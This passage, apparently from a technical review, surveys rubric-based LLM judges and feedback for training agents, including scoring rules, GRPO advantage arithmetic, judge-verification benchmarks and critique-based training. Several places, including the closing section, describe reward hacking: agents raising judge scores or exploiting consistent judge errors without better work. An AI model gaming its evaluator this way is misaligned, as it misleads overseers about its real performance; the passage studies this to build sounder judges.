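If these were the only two attempts in a GRPO group, equal weights would give run A an advantage of +1 and run B an advantage of −1, so the agent would learn to skip the check. The second and third rules would reverse the signs. Under the last rule, both advantages would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. The judge's verdicts are the same under every rule, so these differences come only from the weights.

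An agent's score also depends on whether the scoring rule gives partial credit. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged each task against 3 to 13 yes-or-no criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the weighted credit but met every criterion on only 55.4% of the tasks. The open model Qwen 3.5 35B earned 42.5% of the credit and fully completed 7.6% of the tasks. Partial credit is more useful for training because it separates near misses from hopeless attempts, but the share of tasks fully completed is better for deciding whether a user can rely on the agent.

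Strict rules and caps also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Under the last rule in the table, it would fail about four in ten correctly handled refunds, so hard caps are safest on criteria that code can check, such as eligibility.

*PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses code for this purpose. It trains small models to write tutoring plans, and a plan that would crash gets a fixed penalty meant to outweigh good marks for teaching or personalisation. However, GRPO compares each plan's total with the rest of its group, so if every plan in the group would crash, the penalty cancels out and the other marks decide which plan training encourages.

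Another option is to keep two totals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes SedarEval, a system that adds points for correct behaviour and separately deducts points for errors. The two totals distinguish a correct answer with a penalty from a wrong answer with partial credit, even if both have the same net score.

### Yes-or-no answers or levels

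*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared yes-or-no criteria with three-level criteria, which allow partial credit, for grading research reports written by AI agents. The judges were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agreement with human graders, measured as macro-F1, was 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more discriminating.

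Part of that gap arises because guessing is easier with fewer levels. If the answers are evenly spread, random guessing scores about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Measured from those baselines, the judges achieved roughly 46% of the possible improvement over guessing with two levels and 32% with three. Yes-or-no criteria still do better, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

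When a rubric uses levels, judges tend to come close to the human rating without matching it exactly. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched the human rating on four graded criteria 38–58% of the time and was within one level 85–93% of the time. It tended to avoid the middle of the scale. *Autorubric* warns against concluding that yes-or-no criteria are always better, because its graded and yes-or-no criteria measured different qualities.

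Studies of scale length mostly favour about five levels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that going from three points to five made scores modestly more reliable, but going to seven brought no consistent further gain. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of five to ten points on 30 samples with three judges, and the judges agreed most on the five-point scale, partly because a shorter scale gives them fewer ways to disagree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale.

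What the judge assesses may matter more than the length of the scale. On the 0–5 scale in that last study, a panel of models had a reliability of 0.97 when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only 0.57 when judging the quality of summaries. For people, the figures were 0.98 and 0.93. None of these studies graded an agent's individual actions, so they are only a rough guide for coaches.

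Describing each level also helps. The item-response study found that more detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. MAPPA's scale for mathematics and the middle levels in GPA's prompts lack clear descriptions. By contrast, *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of which values agents act on, ties each of its three levels to behaviour that a judge can observe, so the judge has to match behaviour instead of deciding what a "1" means.

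A graded criterion for the refund reply could give 2 points if the reply states the amount and the reason, 1 if it states only the amount, and 0 if it states neither. The eligibility check should stay a yes-or-no criterion, since partial credit for it would have no clear meaning.

### Whether judges can verify a single criterion

Splitting a rubric into simple criteria only helps if judges can check them. To test this, Peng, Qi and colleagues built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026). Each item consists of an agent's work, one criterion, and a human label for whether the work meets it. The work is a research report in 1,615 items (about 7,000 tokens on average) and a coding agent's full record in the other 843 (about 49,000).

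Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The team then rechecked the disagreements. It had already removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. Real rubrics contain some criteria like these, so the results are closer to a best case.

The team tested 18 judges in spring 2026. Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of met criteria it passes and the percentage of unmet criteria it fails. Guessing would score 50. The table shows some of the results, and its last four columns break down the coding score.

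| Judge | Research | Coding | Tools | Rules | Task | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
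| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| Human groups, average | 94.5 | 90.5 | – | – | – | – |

The best coding judge did about as well as a typical human group. Peng and colleagues stress that it was still 10.6 points short of perfect, but the two human groups averaged only 90.5 against the final labels. The better group reached 94.8.

For coding agents, judges have the most trouble verifying criteria about tool use and rule-following. The median judge scored about 76 on both, compared with about 81 on the requested task and on planning. For research reports, the median was 94 for format but 87 for logic. A coach needs to check how an agent used its tools and whether it followed the rules, so it depends on the criteria that judges verify least well. But small differences in the tools and planning scores mean little. If unmet criteria are spread evenly, each of those categories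 has only about 15 of them, and one changed verdict moves the score by about three points.

Judges made two kinds of mistake. They sometimes accepted partial evidence. For example, GPT-5.4 noticed the similar tests an agent had merged but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained. They also sometimes added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right safeguard because the answer didn't call it "necessary".

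Some mistakes point to a weakness in the criterion. One rule required coding agents to read a file before editing it. When an agent edited a file it had just created, Gemini passed the agent, reasoning that it already knew the contents, but the human label was a fail. The judge's reading is sensible, and if the designers disagree with it, they should add "including files the agent has just created" to the rule.

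The strongest judges also make mostly different errors. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% in research and 21% in coding. A designer could therefore run two different models and have a person review the criteria on which they disagree.

### One criterion per call, and repeated votes

Checking each criterion in a separate call is expensive because the judge has to read the whole record every time. Jang and colleagues still use separate calls, but with a cheap judge that can receive up to 100 screenshots per call. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of checking several criteria in one call, using six judges and a fifth of their benchmark.

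For research reports, putting several criteria in one call changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. For coding records, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five.

The direction of the coding result is credible, but its size is doubtful. A fall of 35 points from GLM-5.1's usual score would put it below chance, which divided attention doesn't easily explain. Peng and colleagues replaced answers they couldn't parse with random verdicts, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted output. The sample was also small, with roughly 170 coding criteria, about 30 of them unmet. It still seems wise to use separate calls for long records and to test any grouping before relying on it.

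Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and it never exceeded 4.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B did 3.6 points worse in coding with nine votes than with one. The majority of its nine verdicts was wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those criteria a single call was right only about 10% of the time. Voting cancels random mistakes, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judge is usually wrong about a criterion.

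### Repeatable scores and right scores

Jia and colleagues tested how often their GPA judges repeat themselves by having Claude Sonnet 4 score the same agent records five times. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between scores for the same item. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled among all the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffled scores would give.

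Suppose three judges each score three plans twice, on a scale from 0 to 3, and disagreement is the squared difference between two scores.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | D_o | D_e | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 0.92 |
| Judge Y | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Judge Z | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Judges X and Y each change one score by one point. Judge X's alpha is still high because its scores separate the bad plan from the good ones. The only variation in Judge Y's scores comes from its inconsistency. Judge Z's scores are fully consistent but contain no information about the plans.

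The table below gives the GPA results and the share of runs in which the judge and a person gave the same score on a three-level scale. The standard deviation is the average variation between repeated scores for one record, after converting scores to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Measure | Alpha | Standard deviation | Same score as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.93 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Tool selection | 0.91 | 0.06 | 87% |
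| Tool calling | 0.88 | 0.07 | 73% |
| Plan adherence | 0.83 | 0.08 | 86% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 0.08 | 88% |
| Plan quality | 0.63 | 0.17 | 70% |

The most repeatable judge agreed with people least often, and the judge that agreed with people most often had the second-lowest alpha. Jia and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.76 between people and the efficiency judge. Ordinary kappa can't exceed the raw rate of agreement, so this figure must come from scores that were grouped or weighted differently. The judge and the person may have mostly agreed on whether a run was inefficient but not on how inefficient it was.

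A repeatable judge can still be wrong. In Im's test, GPT-4.1 mini repeated 98% of its verdicts while passing nearly everything. A judge can't get a high alpha by giving everything the same score, but it can by making the same errors every time. One that scored runs purely by their length would have a perfect alpha.

A low alpha is still a warning, because a judge whose scores are inconsistent must be wrong some of the time. Consistent errors are more dangerous for training, though, because an agent can learn to exploit them, while random errors tend to average out over many attempts.

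### A general part and a part for the task

Each GPA prompt has a fixed definition of its measure and an agent-specific part that describes the system and gives one or two examples of errors. Dong and colleagues also combine general and specific rules. A model uses their general rubric, which sets the principles, to write criteria for each task, and psychologists check and correct those criteria.

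The custom part can make a large difference. Jia and colleagues compared the fixed definitions alone, the fixed definitions with hand-written additions, and prompts rewritten by GEPA, a program that uses a language model to improve prompts. The table gives each judge's recall on the annotated errors.

| Judge and records | Fixed part only | With hand-written part | Rewritten by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
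| Logical consistency, research agents | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Plan quality, research agents | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Tool calling, coding agent | 70.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |

In the last row, the judge did worse with the hand-written additions than with the fixed definition alone. Specific instructions can evidently distract a judge from errors the instructions don't cover.

The rise from 52% to 76% in the share of plan-quality errors found is less impressive than it looks. The test set has only 14 of these errors, so the rewritten prompt found about 10.7 per run instead of 7.3, averaged over three runs. A second model checked whether the judge had found each error, and it was stricter than people, who credited the hand-written prompt with 10 of the 14. These figures also leave out false alarms.

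Raising recall can make scores less repeatable. On the coding agent's records, alpha for the tool-calling judge fell from 0.83 to 0.54 after the rewriting. Jia and colleagues then used OpenEvolve, a different program that repeatedly rewrites prompts, to reduce the variation between repeated scores, and alpha rose to 0.74. For plan quality on the research records, where OpenEvolve started from the hand-written prompt, alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81. The rewritten prompts often had more detailed levels and clearer scoring criteria, which fits the advice to describe each level.

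Reducing variation is a risky goal by itself, because a prompt that always produced a 2 would achieve it perfectly. The rise in alpha shows that the scores still distinguished between plans after OpenEvolve rewrote the prompt, but not that they became more accurate. Anyone who rewrites prompts automatically should optimise for the right verdict on both faulty and clean runs, and treat repeatability as a secondary check.

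### Criteria derived from runs

People who write criteria can't foresee everything an agent will do, and some of the criteria they write are bad. Peng and colleagues reviewed rubrics from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A model can instead draft the rubric and correct it after reading real runs. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a type of job, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them.

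Their agents choose from a library that holds the right skills for the task, two unrelated ones, and three that look suitable but aren't. SkillCoach scores each run on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.40 | opening all the right skills and no others |
| Following | 0.30 | completing the key steps, with visible evidence |
| Composition | 0.20 | doing dependent steps in the right order and passing on the right files |
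| Reflection | 0.10 | visibly checking the result before finishing |

Selection is an F1 score. If an agent opens the two right skills and one wrong one, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Following is a weighted average over the key steps k:

s = Σ w_k · c_k · m_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the importance of the step, c_k is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how fully the agent completed it, and m_k is 1 if the record contains evidence of it and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore gets no credit for a step it only claims to have done. Missing a critical step caps the following score at 0.7. A separate program checks the final result, which doesn't count towards the process score.

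Under the selection rule, opening a skill's instructions counts as selecting it, so an agent that reads two similar skills, rejects the wrong one and uses the right one scores 0.67 for selection. A fairer rule would count a skill as selected only if the agent acts on it.

Models write the rubric in three stages. First, a model extracts the key steps from four sources: the task, the right skills, a reference solution and the program that checks the result. It also gets three sample runs, but only as examples of the format and of common mistakes. Second, GPT-5.5 writes the initial rubric around those steps. Third, a judge applies the rubric to ten real runs, and another model proposes one small change to it based on what went wrong, such as requiring stronger evidence or adding an example of a failure. That model may not change the key steps or the weights.

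The system normally tests each change on five other runs. It accepts the change only if no safeguard gets weaker and the rubric's quality score improves by a set margin. The process stops after six rounds, after three rejections in a row, or when the model has no usable change to propose.

The paper calls these rubrics "self-evolving", which overstates how much they change. The 28 tasks took 94 rounds in total, with a minimum of three and a maximum of six, so at least 20 tasks stopped after exactly three rounds. Under the stopping rules, the rubrics for those tasks can have changed at most twice each. The key steps come mainly from the skills and the reference solution, so the real runs mostly refine criteria already in those documents.

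The changes still seem to have helped. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the initial and final rubrics with human-written references on 50 test cases from ten types of task. Coverage of the points that people considered important rose from 72% to 84%. The final rubric led to the same decision as people about whether to accept a run in 48 of the 50 cases, up from 41 with the initial rubric.

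The process scores are less independent of the outcome than the paper suggests. The published prompts give the judge the result of the final check when it scores following, composition and reflection. A rubric's quality score also depends partly on how well its process scores agree with that result. Both could lead the judge to rate sloppy work more highly because it succeeded. The judge's prompt should leave out the result.

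Zhu and colleagues then used the rubrics to select training examples. They kept only runs that passed the final check and had a process score of at least 0.95, and trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate them. At that threshold, the weights matter much less than they appear to. A run that misses one critical step scores at most 0.91, and a run with no visible check of its result scores at most 0.90, so either fault excludes it.

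The table shows how many of the 50 test cases each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Runs used for training | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| All that passed the final check | 3 | 9 |
| Also selected with the initial rubric | 8 | 14 |
| Also selected with the final rubric | 12 | 16 |
| Final rubric without the following score | 5 | 8 |
| Final rubric without the composition score | 9 | 13 |
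| Final rubric without the reflection score | 12 | 14 |

Selecting runs with the final rubric led to 28 successes across the two models, compared with 12 when selecting by outcome alone. This is good evidence that some successful runs are bad examples to learn from. The evidence for revising the rubric is weaker, because the final rubric led to only six more successes than the initial one out of 100 attempts, which could be chance. Most of the benefit came from having a rubric with concrete key steps, and removing the score for following those steps hurt results the most. A team with limited time should therefore start by listing the steps that matter and the evidence that would show each one was done.

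## Kinds of feedback and how each is used in training

A judge applying a rubric may write several paragraphs about a run. The agent might receive all of that text, a single number, or something in between. The form of this feedback determines which training methods are possible.

### Six messages about one refund

Suppose a customer returns €80 headphones to the shop, which charges an €8 restocking fee. The agent finds her account, looks up the order and reads the policy. It then refunds the full €80 without running the eligibility check, which would have authorised €72. The table gives one example of each kind of feedback on this run.

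| Kind | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail. |
| Graded score | 0.4 |
| Critique | You issued the refund without checking eligibility, and you ignored the restocking fee in the policy you had just read. |
| Suggestion | Next time, check eligibility first and refund the amount the check returns. |
| Corrected action | The fourth call should have been `check_eligibility`, with the order number. |
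| General lesson | Before doing something you can't undo, confirm what you are authorised to do. |

A verdict or a score can serve directly as a reward. A critique points out a mistake but leaves the agent to fix it. A corrected action is the easiest to imitate, but it demands the most from the judge, which must be able to both spot the mistake and do the task. A general lesson can help with other tasks, such as cancelling a flight, but may be too vague to change anything. Suggestions can also give away the answer. If told "refund €72", the agent could succeed on its next attempt without learning to check.

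*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter list of feedback types, taken from research on education. Its eight sets of problems range from writing poems to parking a simulated car, and agents learn from feedback in words instead of rewards. The feedback can describe current performance, explain past behaviour, or suggest future behaviour, including things to avoid. Verdicts and scores belong to the first type, critiques to the second, and suggestions to the third. A corrected action is a very specific suggestion. General lessons don't clearly fit any of these types because the feedback concerns the task at hand.

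A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), orders training methods by how much they compress the judge's words, from full critiques down to a single number. It warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow incorrect critiques. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that mixed feedback has no natural score. For example, it is unclear what number should stand for "the amount is wrong, but the reply is clear and kind".

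### Retrying, retraining and rewriting

Developers can put feedback in the agent's context and let the agent try again, which helps only with the current task. They can also use the feedback to train the agent's weights, or give it to another model that rewrites the agent's prompt or code.

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) studied the rewriting approach in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*. They cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, and suspect this is because it is hard to choose what the rewriting model should see. In one experiment, a model improved programs that play Atari games, seeing either a single move and its reward or a longer stretch of play before each rewrite. The longer record gave better results in four games and worse in the other four. In another, a model improved a prompt after seeing feedback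 on one, three or five examples at a time. Larger batches often helped early on, but progress could then stall.

A critique of a whole run is therefore not always more useful for rewriting than a comment on one action. Nie and colleagues found a rule for dividing a fixed amount of context between more runs and longer records. They tuned it on command-line tasks, and on software tasks it came within 1% of the best setting they tried for each amount of context.

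### One judge, three uses

Fan and colleagues compared critiques, scores and a combination of the two, all from one judge, their Agent Reasoning Reward Model (Agent-RRM). The judge reads a whole trajectory and produces, in order, an analysis of the reasoning and tool use, a short critique for the agent, and a score from 0 to 1. It is prompted to check whether the agent called tools when it needed them, invented arguments or file names, repeated calls without a purpose, or relied on unverified guesses. It is also instructed not to give the right answer or hint at it.

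Both the judge and the agent started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The judge's training data came from the trajectories of eight models, chosen to show it many kinds of mistake. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a three-part assessment of each trajectory. Fan and colleagues trained the judge to imitate 28,000 of these assessments, then trained it with GRPO on another 90,000 examples. Because the labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, the judge may have learned to miss the same kinds of mistake as that model. They measured the judge's quality only through its effect on agents.

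They used the judge in three ways:

- **Critiques only.** The untrained agent attempts a question, reads its own attempt and the critique, and tries again. Only the second attempt counts, and the agent's weights don't change.
- **Scores only.** The agent trains with GRPO on eight attempts per question. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.3 times the judge's score.
- **Scores and critiques.** The agent makes eight attempts, receives a critique of each, and makes eight more. All 16 get the same kind of reward and form one group for GRPO. After training, the agent works without critiques.

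Before reinforcement learning, the trained agents also imitated 55,600 successful runs by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows results on GAIA and three other benchmarks. WebWalkerQA and xbench test web research, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems.

| Agent | GAIA, right out of 103 | WebWalkerQA | xbench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 (21.4%) | 29.0% | 9% | 46.7% |
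| Untrained, critiques only | 26 (25.2%) | 35.5% | 15% | 56.7% |
| Trained without the judge | 35 (34.0%) | 43.5% | 32% | 50.0% |
| Trained with scores | 38 (36.9%) | 45.3% | 41% | 53.3% |
| Trained with scores and critiques | 45 (43.7%) | 46.2% | 43% | 60.0% |

Training without the judge produced the largest gain on GAIA, 13 more correct answers. Adding the judge's scores raised the total by another three, which could easily be luck, and adding its critiques raised it by seven more.

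The gain from critiques was unusually large on GAIA. Across all 12 benchmarks in the study, the median gain from adding scores was 2.5 percentage points, and adding critiques brought a median further gain of 1.3. Still, the agent trained with both did better than the one trained with scores alone on ten benchmarks, tied on one and did slightly worse on one, so the gain from critiques is probably real.

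### Critiques or extra attempts?

An agent that gets a critique also gets a second try, and either could explain the improvement. Some evidence suggests that the critiques help the untrained agent. In another test by Fan and colleagues, the same agent made three independent attempts at each GAIA question, and at least one attempt was right on 25 questions. When the agent received critiques, its second attempts alone were right on 26. However, those attempts could also build on what the first ones had found.

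It is still unclear whether the critiques themselves improve the trained agent, because adding them also doubled the number of attempts per question from eight to 16, which helps by itself. If an agent has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, but all 16 fail only 19% of the time. With 16 attempts, the agent therefore has a correct answer to learn from much more often, even if the critiques are useless.

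Two control runs would help to separate the effects, but Fan and colleagues report neither. In one, the agent would make 16 independent attempts. In the other, it would make eight second attempts after a plain request to try again. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) comes close to the second. It took questions that trained models had failed in all four tries and gave the models one of three messages: a verdict, a verdict with the right answer, or a step-by-step critique. All three led to some successful corrections, so part of a critique's value may come just from telling the model that something is wrong.

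Fan and colleagues published two examples that support different conclusions. In one, the agent has to find the explosive force of the Tunguska event in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and name an American nuclear test of the same size. It guesses five megatons from search results. The critique is that it never opened the encyclopaedia page. On the second attempt, the agent opens the page, finds 15 megatons and answers correctly.

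In the other example, four painters work three-eighths of a day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each worked. The agent correctly calculates 189 and then wrongly divides by four. The critique cites a missing `print` statement and doesn't mention the division, but the agent's second attempt is still right.

### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO cancels out uniform leniency, and for the same reason it cancels out a judge that gives every attempt the same score. Let y_i be the outcome of attempt i, s_i the judge's score and λ the weight on that score. The reward is:

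R_i = y_i + λ·s_i

If every attempt gets the same score s, the average reward is the average outcome plus λ·s. Subtracting the average from each reward removes the judge's contribution:

R_i − mean(R) = (y_i + λ·s) − (mean(y) + λ·s) = y_i − mean(y)

Adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation either, so the advantages are the same as without a judge. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a training method called TraceLift. It also proves that when the reward is the judge's score times a measure of success, a constant score still doesn't change which attempts rank higher.

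The next table works through four attempts, two of which succeed, with a weight of 0.3.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward if every score is 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Advantage | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Scores that differ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Advantage | +1.10 | +0.88 | −0.86 | −1.13 |

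When the scores differ, training favours the better of two successes and discourages the worse of two failures more strongly. The judge's score adds at most 0.3, so it can't raise a failure above a success.

That protection disappears when all four attempts fail, because the rewards then differ only in the judge's scores. The weight on those scores cancels out, since it multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation. A weight of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages as 0.3.

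| All four attempts fail | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that differ clearly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Advantage | +1.31 | −0.09 | +0.26 | −1.49 |
| Scores that differ slightly | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Advantage | −0.45 | +1.34 | −1.34 | +0.45 |

If the judge is right, process scoring is most useful in the first pair of rows, because the agent learns from a task it can't yet do. In the second pair, the four runs may be equally bad and their scores may differ only because of noise, yet the advantages are just as large. If two runs in the group had succeeded, the same small differences would change each advantage by only about 0.006.

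One remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce the largest advantage in the last row from 1.34 to 0.0045. Another is to skip groups whose scores vary no more than the judge's repeated scores of a single run.

Nearly constant scores occur in practice. Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, use a detailed rubric to score reasoning during training. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. At that rate, if the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight samples would get eight identical scores.

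### Rewarding plans that help

TraceLift ties the judge's score to a measured effect. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning for a problem, and a second model with fixed weights, the executor, turns it into code or an answer. The planner's reward is:

R = 0.5·y + 0.5·m·u

Here y is 1 if the executor's result passes the tests, and m is a trained judge's score for the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. Han and colleagues estimate each rate from three tries.

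Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three tries without the plan and in all three with it, so u is 0.67. If the judge gives the plan 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.8. If the plan makes no difference, the judge's score adds nothing. If the plan makes the executor worse, a higher score increases the penalty, so the planner can't raise its reward with harmful reasoning that sounds good.

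Han and colleagues trained the judge on groups containing one good version of the reasoning for a problem and several versions with a planted flaw, such as a missing edge case or mixed-up units. On 299 new groups for school mathematics problems, the judge scored the good version above a flawed one 99% of the time. The test used the same kinds of artificial flaws as the training, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

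The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B as a planner for coding problems and varied the reward. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages on four benchmarks, which have 1,228 items in total.

| Reward used in training | Items solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 620 |
| Outcome only | 642 |
| Outcome plus the trained judge's score, without uplift | 633 |
| Outcome plus the prompted judge's score times uplift | 633 |
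| Trained judge's score times uplift, without outcome | 647 |
| Full TraceLift reward | 674 |

Adding the trained judge's score directly to the reward didn't help, even though this judge was nearly perfect on the artificial flaws. The planner solved nine fewer items than with outcomes alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The same scores helped once the reward also depended on uplift. The prompted judge, which gave almost everything the top score, did no better than outcomes alone, as the lemma predicts.

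The full reward also beat outcome-only training on every benchmark for two other small models, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the paper describes its main results as averages over three runs, but the coding figures all correspond to whole numbers of solved items, which would rarely happen if the three runs gave different results. The method also needs results that a program can check and several extra executor runs for each plan.

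### From assessment to lesson to training

Ye and colleagues remove the score from training altogether. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, training takes five steps:

1. The agent writes an answer to a request.
2. The coach compares the answer with a rubric for that request, point by point.
3. The coach condenses its assessment into a general lesson. For a travel guide full of superlatives, the lesson includes advice to use varied, specific descriptions.
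4. A copy of the original agent, called the teacher, receives the request with the lesson placed before it.
5. Training makes the agent's word choices more like the teacher's.

In the last step, the teacher doesn't write a new answer. Both models process the answer the agent has already written, and at each token (a word or part of a word) they give a probability for every possible continuation. The training loss is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

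L = (1/T) · Σ_t D_KL( agent(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) )

Here x is the request, e is the lesson, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and T is the number of tokens. D_KL is zero when the two models agree.

The refund desk can illustrate this, although Ye and colleagues tested only single answers. Suppose the agent has read the policy and its next call has a 70% chance of being `issue_refund` and a 30% chance of being `check_eligibility`. With the lesson about authorisation in its prompt, the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The difference is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58, and training moves the agent towards the check. At a token that the lesson doesn't affect, such as a closing bracket, the two models' probabilities already match, so nothing changes. The lesson therefore provides a form of credit assignment, whereas GRPO with one reward per answer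 gives every token the same advantage.

Ye and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to the fact that a lesson can carry more information than a score. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a lesson of 1,024 tokens could in theory carry about 17,600 bits. They acknowledge that the usable amount may be far smaller. One published lesson, about answering factual questions, mostly recommends accuracy, clarity and directness, advice the agent presumably didn't need.

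The results favour training on lessons over training on scores alone. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, on 7,500 requests from real users. The judge or coach was either a frozen copy of the agent or GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first results column covers 250 new requests of the same type, and the other two cover benchmarks that the agents had not trained on. Each cell gives the result of score-only training first, then that of training on lessons.

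| Agent and feedback model | New requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, its own copy | 79.2 → 80.0 | 37.3 → 40.0 | 18.4 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | 80.4 → 80.7 | 38.2 → 37.4 | 19.2 → 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, its own copy | 76.0 → 77.1 | 45.9 → 50.8 | 42.1 → 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPT-4o | 76.8 → 78.2 | 44.7 → 48.5 | 40.3 → 46.2 |

With two further benchmarks included, lessons did better than scores in 18 of 20 comparisons. On a sample of the training requests, however, lessons produced a smaller gain than scores. This suggests that the score-trained agent had partly learned to get higher scores from its judge in ways that didn't carry over to new requests. GPT-4o graded all these results and had also written the rubrics, but Ye and colleagues saw the same trends with a stronger grader.

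A smaller experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B as the agent and Qwen3-4B as the coach, shows which part of the method helps. The last column gives accuracy on a separate instruction-following test.

| What guided the training | New requests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Score only | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Teacher reads the full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Teacher reads only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6 |
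| Teacher reads one of nine stock directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Teacher reads the lesson | 68.6 | 68.8 |

A teacher that read only the rubric, with no assessment of the agent's answers, produced 3.3 of the 3.8 points gained on new requests. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the teacher what a good answer contains. The clearer advantage of the lessons was that they didn't harm the agent's ability to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues think critiques and rubrics push the teacher towards writing like an evaluator, and that the agent then copies that style.

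The original teacher also limits how much the agent can learn, because it is the agent's first version with advice in its prompt. If that version can't do something even when told how, the lesson won't help. Updating the teacher after each pass through the data raised Qwen3-8B's score on new requests from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on following instructions fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general requests without lessons brought that accuracy back up to 79.9%.

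### Higher scores without better work

An agent that trains on a judge's scores may raise them without improving its work, which is a form of reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

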